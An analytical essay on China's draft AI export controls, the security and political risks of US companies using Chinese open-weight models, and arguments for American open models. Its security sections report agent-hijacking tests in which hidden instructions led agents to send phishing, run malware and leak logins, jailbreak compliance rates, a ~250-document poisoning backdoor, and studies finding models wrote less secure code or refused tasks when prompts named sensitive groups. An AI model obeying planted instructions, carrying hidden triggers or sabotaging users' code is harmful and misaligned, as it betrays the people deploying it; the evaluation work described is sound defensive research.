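On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

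- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures when the developer exports it.

Reports differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, describes them as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. That would exempt many large models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) treats training on important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence, and ChinaTalk also reads the three thresholds as alternatives. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the same reading. It also notes that the draft's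 exemption for models trained on very little important data (at most 0.1%, with other safeguards) does not automatically free them from the size, computing and ranking tests. The lawyers' reading is therefore very likely right, and a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence regardless of its training data.

The computing threshold would currently cover nothing. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The size test matters more, because four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking test would be harder to avoid. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety and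 training efficiency, and the draft names no official ranking. Chinese open-weight models are popular enough on OpenRouter that usage alone could bring in some that are much less capable than the best closed models.

For open-weight releases, the exemptions matter as much as the thresholds. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release, so people can keep using K3 and other published models. A new open-source release above a threshold would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue more or less on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

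The draft also makes closed models slightly more attractive. A Chinese company could sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or online service without any licence. Putting the same model on computers abroad would count as an export, although the company might get an automatic licence for a cloud it owned. Colville thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers. The draft adds a burden to publishing, which is small if automatic licences really are automatic and large if officials start using them to review releases.

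Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explain the timing of the controls by saying that China used to import technology and now exports it too. A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), describes the listed technologies as strategic assets that give China bargaining power against American chip controls. On this account, governments, like companies, have more reason to keep a technology to themselves once it is good enough to be worth protecting.

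### Registrations and weaker cyber capabilities

One part of the plan took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. Publishing weights may not count as an export for this purpose, but the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which could include open-source releases.

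Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to open-source their models and license them overseas. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The account made registration sound more like permission than the lawyers did. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because of a high ranking or a forthcoming model. If the claim is true, Beijing approved open releases by two leading developers within a week of announcing the rules.

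The draft is stricter about cyberattack tools. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences do not cover banned technology. A developer whose general model is very good at hacking might reasonably worry about this ban. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, so the October draft can't be the only reason for developers' caution.

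Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method removes the risk completely. K3 also remains available with its cyber skills intact. Even so, if Chinese developers keep leaving this material out, the open frontier could advance more slowly in hacking than in other fields. An American model that matched the newest Chinese releases on general tests could then exceed the open frontier in cyber capability, unless its developer left out similar material.

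Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but the final catalogue had apparently not been published by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, describes the scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still calls the rules proposed. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips got worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department released rules against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries, and the next day China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could use the catalogue to retaliate, by tightening the final text or processing licences slowly, though it has not announced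 plans to do so.

### A threat that is fading, or a market that is opening

Chinese developers may publish fewer strong models in 2027 even if Beijing does not intervene. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American defences against distillation were partly responsible and that the new chip rules could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The same report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says Moonshot expects to release major models every year or more, instead of every six months, if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

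These estimates come from anonymous sources and depend on how strictly Washington applies its rules. Overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei on domestic chips. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but which the company says performs like models three or four times as large. If that is accurate, Chinese developers can make progress without huge models and are less likely to cross Beijing's 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

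Chip shortages delay models but give developers more reason to publish the ones they finish, whereas Beijing's controls could keep finished models in China. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published after the draft by CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes this as a possible shift in Beijing's policy.

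If Chinese developers publish strong models less often, Washington has less reason to race, because an American developer can match the best of those models with fewer releases and has more time to test each one. A policy based on the pace of mid-2026, when Chinese companies released one leading model after another, might commit the United States to overtaking competitors that had slowed down or stopped publishing.

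Hsu draws the opposite lesson in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*. He argues that Chinese generosity was always temporary and that Beijing's talks with developers gave the United States a brief opening. He wants America and its allies to build open-weight models at scale and release new versions on a dependable schedule, so that people who build on these models can rely on getting updates.

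The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Hsu's argument is mainly about reliability. A customer who fears that the next Qwen will come without weights has a reason to switch to an American model that is only as good as the current Qwen. That supports regularly releasing American models that match Chinese ones. It supports releasing better ones only if customers would otherwise refuse to switch, which is less likely when the Chinese supply is less reliable.

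Hsu's harder problem is finding a company to publish open models. When free Chinese models get worse relative to closed American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge more for what they already sell, so R rises for them and publishing becomes less attractive. The companies with the most reason to publish are American developers that trail the leaders, and Nvidia, which profits from the chips that run the models.

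## Risks of relying on Chinese models, and proposals to restrict them

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to Reuters. The risk depends partly on who runs the server and partly on what training put into the weights. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines keeps its customers' data away from China, but any faults in the weights remain.

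### What changes when an American company hosts the model

DeepSeek's own app sends every prompt to DeepSeek, which can store it and might have to hand it to the Chinese government. A company that hosts the weights itself avoids this, because weights can't open a network connection on their own. The China technology expert Samm Sacks, quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model.

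She is right about data, but her claim is too broad when applied to safety. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which read email, browse websites and run programs. An agent on an American server can still send a file to the wrong person if an attacker tricks it or if it was trained to. The host can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can access, but only if the host knows the restrictions are needed.

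| Risk | Developer's servers in China | American company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or Chinese government reads the prompts | yes | no |
| Developer changes the model or cuts off access | yes | no, though new versions may stop coming |
| Model helps with harmful requests | yes, apart from the developer's filters | yes, unless the host adds filters |
| Attacker takes control of an agent | yes | yes, but the host can restrict its tools |
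| Answers favour Beijing's views | yes | yes, unless fine-tuning removes the slant |
| Model writes insecure code | yes | yes, though reviewers may catch some of it |
| Training planted a hidden behaviour | possible | possible |

Tests run on downloaded weights are the most useful to an American company that hosts its own model, because tests of a Chinese app also measure any filters the developer has added to the app.

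### Weak safeguards and hijacked agents

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first large comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large security gaps. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

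CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during an unrelated task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

The hijacking result matters more than the 94% figure to a company that relies on the model, because a hijacked agent harms the company that deployed it. The 94% figure mostly concerns what a malicious user can get out of the model, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away anyway.

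Part of the gap may come from filters around the models rather than from their weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic has the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI must have used those two through a service, where the provider may also filter requests. An American company hosting DeepSeek could add filters too.

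In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI's scores support this for closed models but not for open ones. A later CAISI table, published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, compares gpt-oss with DeepSeek V3.1 on eight benchmarks. The American model, gpt-oss, scored higher on both cyber tests (42.2% to 36.7% and 49.5% to 40.0%) and lower on the other six, including a software engineering test (42.6% to 54.8%). A company that replaced DeepSeek with gpt-oss in late 2025 would probably have gained security and lost some ability at most other work.

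The security gap also varies a lot between Chinese developers. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

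GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, with no stated bad intent. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. For these tests, CAISI turned on the American developers' filters and added none to the Chinese models. That is how users would normally encounter each model, but it again may exaggerate the difference between the weights themselves.

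So the "12 times as likely" figure applies to one developer's models from 2025. A company choosing a model at the end of 2026 should test the model it plans to use.

### Political slant

NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, a share similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its DeepSeek report, so the results of the two reports are not comparable.

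The slant in Chinese models is a modest problem for an American company whose customers write in English, and the company can check for it. It is more serious for a newspaper, a school or a service for Chinese-speaking Americans. Running a model on an American server does not remove the slant, because it is in the model's weights.

### Insecure code

More worryingly, political training may affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this on the full R1 model, using the downloaded weights, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the instruction that precedes each task. One version asked for code and gave no further detail; others said who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each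 combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the code for security, and its scores agreed with a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 responses.

R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the instruction gave no extra detail, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

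The Tibet figure alone would not prove much. Each version of the instruction produced 250 responses (50 × 5). If the baseline also rests on 250, and the responses are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.75 points, so 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 versions, we would expect one or two increases that large by chance alone. This calculation is rough, and comparing results task by task would be more sensitive. Stronger evidence comes from the fact that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all made the code significantly less secure. Beijing is especially sensitive about these subjects, and the increases are unlikely to have fallen on all three by chance.

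R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. It often worked out a full plan for the task and then declined. Because CrowdStrike used the raw weights, no outside filter can explain the refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The same problem appeared, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. A company could therefore encounter the flaw even in a model built on an American one, if that model was trained on R1's outputs.

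Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, ran a similar experiment with more recent models in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the instruction said the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models worsened by 5% and 20%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's improved by 18%.

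These results are weaker than the headline number suggests. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but only 1,016 of them received a vulnerability score. That is an average of seven or eight results for each combination of the five models and 27 versions of the instruction, although Booz Allen repeated its most important tests up to 15 times. The published chart compares the American agency only with an instruction that names nobody. Without a figure for, say, a Chinese agency, readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans or for government offices in general.

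The appendix also states that every Chinese model always refused to help US agencies with tasks aimed at China but agreed to identical tasks aimed at Russia. But the highest refusal rate on Booz Allen's own chart is 80%, and other models refused far less often. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". Booz Allen has also invested in tools for testing foreign models, so it stands to gain if the government worries about those models.

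CrowdStrike's prompts included American companies and organisations "based in the USA", but its examples of harmful triggers are all topics that Beijing treats as sensitive, so its study does not clearly support Booz Allen's finding about American government users. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that some Chinese models write worse code in some political contexts and that ordinary benchmarks would not detect this. The effect is an average over many responses, so a buyer who tries a prompt once could easily see nothing wrong. Kimi K2.5, on which Anysphere built its coding model, was the only Chinese model that did not get worse in Booz Allen's main test.

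### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that mixing about 250 documents into the training data was enough to plant one in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker apparently needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

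This makes it easier for outsiders to tamper with a model, because somebody could post 250 documents online and wait for a developer to collect them. American developers also train on text from the internet, so the finding isn't a reason to distrust Chinese models in particular. A developer that wanted to plant a backdoor in its own model would not need this method, since it controls all its training data. The experiment also planted a harmless behaviour in models less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a large model write subtly flawed code for one target while passing every other test.

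Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese government, or a developer acting for it, has planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. Booz Allen examined about 460,000 lines of generated code and found no models inserting backdoors. It also has no proof that anyone deliberately introduced the ordinary flaws in the code.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. Senator Tom Cotton, in a letter to Lutnick that Semafor obtained, wrote that "auditing produces limited assurances", and he is right, because an evaluator can send a model a million prompts and never hit on the phrase that triggers a backdoor. But a government that hid a backdoor in public weights would leave evidence on thousands of computers it doesn't control, and a single discovery could end foreign trust in Chinese models. That gives Beijing a reason to avoid using a backdoor casually, but less reason to avoid keeping one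 for a crisis. Buyers can reasonably ignore this risk when choosing a model for a photo-editing app, but probably not when choosing one to write code for power stations.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Senator Hawley introduced the broadest bill nine days after R1's release. It would prohibit AI imports from China and exports to it, AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and investment in Chinese AI development, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. An individual who downloaded a model such as R1 could face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and a company could face a fine of $100 million, according to TechInformed (2025). The bill makes no exception based on where the model runs, so a researcher studying R1's faults on an offline computer would seemingly be importing Chinese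 AI, just like someone using DeepSeek's app.

Other proposals cover only sensitive users. MarketBeat reports that in June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Cotton wants a ban to cover government contractors as well, and Booz Allen would add critical infrastructure. Including contractors makes sense if the main worry is insecure code, because they write much of the software agencies use.

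The administration has also considered measures that need no new law:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies may not send goods, software or technology to a listed company without a licence, which the department would probably refuse.
- The Treasury could impose sanctions. Bessent tied his July threat to proof that a company had stolen American technology through distillation, not to any danger in using its models.
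- Washington could stop American cloud companies from doing business with the developers, or make them liable for the Chinese models they host.

Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its weights, because the list governs what Americans send to a company. It might still discourage companies from using them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a policy of this kind, in which officials create just enough legal risk that regulated businesses avoid Chinese models.

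Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify companies that improperly copy American models and consider blacklisting and sanctioning them. Like Bessent's threat, the bill targets copying, so it would not penalize a Chinese developer that had copied no American model, even if its code was insecure.

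### The case for restrictions and the replies

The case for banning Chinese models in sensitive settings rests on the limits of testing. If nobody can rule out a hidden behaviour, and a failure could disable a weapon or a power grid, an agency should avoid models whose makers answer to a rival government. The agency loses little by doing so as long as an adequate American model exists. Booz Allen adds that China already keeps American frontier models out of its own government.

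The case for a wider ban is mostly about dependence. Booz Allen compares Chinese models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and the United States is now spending billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because changing the model behind an app is much easier than replacing radio masts, and developers on OpenRouter switch between models within weeks. However, code that a model has already written stays in place after a company stops using the model, and that code may be hard to find.

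In a July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei gave two reasons for opposing a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. Barring American businesses from using published Chinese models would not prevent that, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army. He also worries that criminals will misuse capable models, but they "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban on business use would not stop them. He wants mandatory safety testing, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

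This is a good reply to people who want a ban to prevent misuse, but it doesn't address the concern of Cotton and Booz Allen, who worry about the harm a flawed model does to the honest companies and agencies that rely on it. Those companies and agencies would obey a ban. Cotton and Booz Allen disagree with Amodei about which risk matters, and a person could accept his whole argument and still want to keep Chinese models out of the Defense Department.

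A wide ban would also raise costs, by an amount that depends on the task. NIST claimed in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By April 2026 the comparison had shifted. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it on cost. DeepSeek's costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. On a task where DeepSeek costs 53% less, a company forced to switch to GPT-5.4 mini would pay slightly more than twice as much (1 ÷ 0.47). It would also lose the option of running the model itself, because GPT-5.4 mini is closed. In the terms used earlier, a ban would lower the best open-weight model legally available to Americans from C to U, while everyone abroad could still use C.

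Companies that sell closed models would benefit from less competition, though Amodei says that protecting them has never been his goal. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied privately for restrictions on Chinese models. That doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, since a company can oppose a blanket ban and favour narrower limits. Nvidia and Microsoft, on the other side, make money when people run free models, so both sides have a financial interest in how the security risk is judged. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

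Restrictions on American hosts could make the data problem worse. Ball warned that if big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, startups would turn to less reputable providers. Some might use the developers' own services in China, where their data would be least safe. A policy meant to protect data would instead steer users towards American hosts.

Restrictions could also provoke retaliation. Semafor reports that Beijing has vowed to respond if the United States sanctions Chinese AI companies. China has the means to retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American defence companies, carmakers and chip manufacturers need. This threat seems to have influenced Washington more than any argument about code. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek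 to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had added no company from any country to the list for eight months, the longest gap in more than a decade.

### What Washington had decided by December 2026

As of 20 November, when Reuters reported on the disclosure plan, the administration had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and no sanctions on their developers. In July, senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and the cloud ban, but backed off after the technology industry protested. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the expected Entity List action over distillation had not come, and it still had not come by 20 November.

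Booz Allen reports that the Defense Department and some other agencies had already banned Chinese models from their systems, for both employees and contractors. Hawley's bill had only been introduced, according to PolicyRisk's copy of its record in August. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

The White House told American developers on 4 August that its voluntary programme for testing advanced models would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CAISI can still download and test these models, as it did with GLM-5.2.

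The toughest measure of the autumn was the November rule on overseas chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule limits sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. It is aimed at future Chinese models, and Americans can still use the existing ones.

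The disclosure plan was the main proposal still under discussion. The Treasury and the White House science office had talked about making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped to discourage its use without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Customers would learn little about their risk from a notice that gave only the model's country of origin. A company running a well-tested Qwen model on its own servers would have to post the same warning as one sending customer records to China, unless the rule also required companies to say who hosts the model.

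## What American open models would gain and what they would cost

A federal agency loses little by avoiding Chinese models if it has an adequate American one. Most people who want American open models hope they will also bring cheaper AI for business, a stronger base for research, and influence abroad. But Americans can already download Chinese models such as Kimi K3 for free, so for each of these goals, an American release is worth only what it adds to what those models already offer.

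### The economic case

The companies that signed the letter of 24 July 2026 argue that open weights widen access to AI, because a startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. Many firms can adapt and host the same model, and competition among them lowers prices. Customers also get more control, because they can keep their data in-house, change suppliers and keep what they add by fine-tuning.

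These benefits are real, but a manufacturer that fine-tunes Qwen on its own servers already gets all of them. The signatories wrote mainly to stop Washington from restricting open weights, and their reasoning applies to Chinese weights as well as American ones. DoorDash, which uses Kimi for some of its internal work, is on the later list of signatories that Microsoft published. The extra gain from an American model goes mostly to buyers who can't or won't use a Chinese one, such as defence contractors. Everyone else gets a fallback in case the supply of Chinese models ends. The letter includes no estimate of the value of either benefit.

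The signatories also give little support to releasing open models more capable than existing ones. They write that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model", and they advise organisations to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised ones for the rest. They ask the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, avoid premature restrictions, and not treat all distillation as theft.

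The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many of them make money when people run open models, including chip makers, cloud companies and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. On the day the letter came out, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown.

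Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, which would have been hard to predict from their revenue alone. But the letter commits nobody to publishing a model, and not signing might have made them look keen to see competitors banned. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that either would publish a model as good as K3.

### Research and a secure supply

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study of model downloads described earlier, made a more specific proposal in August 2025. His ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project is a campaign for American developers to build leading open models again. He makes the case in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects.

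Lambert's main concern is research. Academics need models they can take apart and retrain, and a strong open model quickly becomes the basis for thousands of papers. His example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks a model's answers to problems such as mathematics questions and rewards the correct ones. Researchers have tested this method largely on Qwen. If it works well there, they can't easily tell whether the improvement comes from the method or from something in Alibaba's unpublished training data. They could check with a fully open American model, because its training data would be public.

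Lambert asks for a family of models in many sizes, some small enough to run on a phone, and a group of large models that "should be the best models in the world" while being cheaper and easier to modify than closed ones. Publishing one of the large models would be an exceeding release if it beat the best Chinese model.

The research argument is much stronger for a family of models in different sizes than for the largest models. A university group can retrain a model with 7 billion parameters on a few chips, but very few groups could do much with one the size of K3. Researchers want models capable enough for their results to matter, but they don't need the best one.

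Lambert's other reason is security of supply. When he wrote, five Chinese laboratories had open models that equalled or beat the best American one, while the United States depended on Meta. He was right to worry, because eight months later Meta replaced Llama with a closed model. But that also shows that having an American supplier doesn't guarantee continued access to new open models. Several developers with different sources of funding would be safer than one, whatever their nationality.

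### How much influence adoption brings

Many advocates in Washington care most about influence abroad. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats open models as a source of soft power. It recommends that the United States support its open developers, adjust its export controls and encourage permissive licences to counter the influence China hopes to gain. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS, warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

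These arguments assume that a country gains some hold over the people who build on its models. Two Asian projects built on Chinese models are a good test of that assumption. The Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national programme built a version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. Nobody can take those weights back, so any leverage would have to come from later versions.

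Rakuten will want a better base model at some point, and Beijing could refuse it one under the draft export controls. But Rakuten could fine-tune somebody else's model instead. Singapore's programme had already built versions of Sea-Lion on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before it used Qwen. A threat to withhold updates is weaker when developers have good alternatives, so a good American open model would reduce China's leverage even over people who never switched to it.

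Technical standards could be another source of influence. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Chinese laboratories' advances in architecture and training have become industry standards. That is a sign of prestige, but anyone can use a published technique without permission. A standard gives its owner leverage when it ties users to something the owner can withhold, such as chips. Hsu writes that China is trying to build the software that connects its models to Huawei's chips. He wants American developers to work with the makers of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models, so that open models run well on American hardware. If he is right about where the leverage lies, this work matters more than small benchmark gains.

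The remaining gains would come from habit and goodwill. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might think better of China, and that Qwen's users might send more business to Chinese cloud companies. USCC describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. If that loop were strong, an early leader would tend to stay ahead.

Developers' loyalty to a model family seems fairly weak. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 was still the most downloaded in its size class in May 2026, but most developers seem to move on within a year or two once something better appears. China's lead is therefore less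 alarming than it looks, and a single spectacular American release would not bring lasting influence either.

One could object that the United States already has plenty of influence through its closed models, which earn most of the money and which Washington can withhold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. R Street, which opposes such restrictions, says the episode helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington could shut off American models.

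A foreign government choosing a model for its hospitals might well prefer open weights because nobody can switch them off, which is also why their supplier has so little leverage. This customer's realistic alternative to an American open model is a Chinese one, so the success of closed American models does not fully answer the objection that America is losing ground. Still, the United States would gain very little control, and its potential gains are mostly goodwill, some business for its chip and cloud companies, and a weaker Chinese hold on the market.

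### The American supply at the end of 2026

The United States has more open-weight developers than it did when Lambert wrote, though the best-known models are far smaller than K3.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Licence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | buyers of its closed models |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Olmo 3, November 2025 | up to 32 billion | Apache 2.0, with data and code | donors, a federal agency and Nvidia |
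| Arcee AI | Trinity Large, January 2026 | 400 billion | Apache 2.0 | venture investors |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | 120 billion | Nvidia's own open licence | buyers of its chips |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and, unlike K3's licence, sets no revenue limit. Trinity Large, the biggest model in the table, has a seventh of K3's parameters.

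Other American companies have started or resumed releasing open models. Google publishes the Gemma family and IBM the Granite family. In the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling and Meta released Muse Glimmer. The startup Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, in a round led by Nvidia, to build frontier open models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells computing to people who run these models, judged in mid-2026 that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family led the American open models in quality and speed.

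Ai2's model is the only one in the table that is fully open in the sense a researcher needs. Its federal support comes through a project called OMAI. In 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million to the project and Nvidia committed $77 million. Nvidia says its share includes computer systems with its Blackwell Ultra chips and the software to run them.

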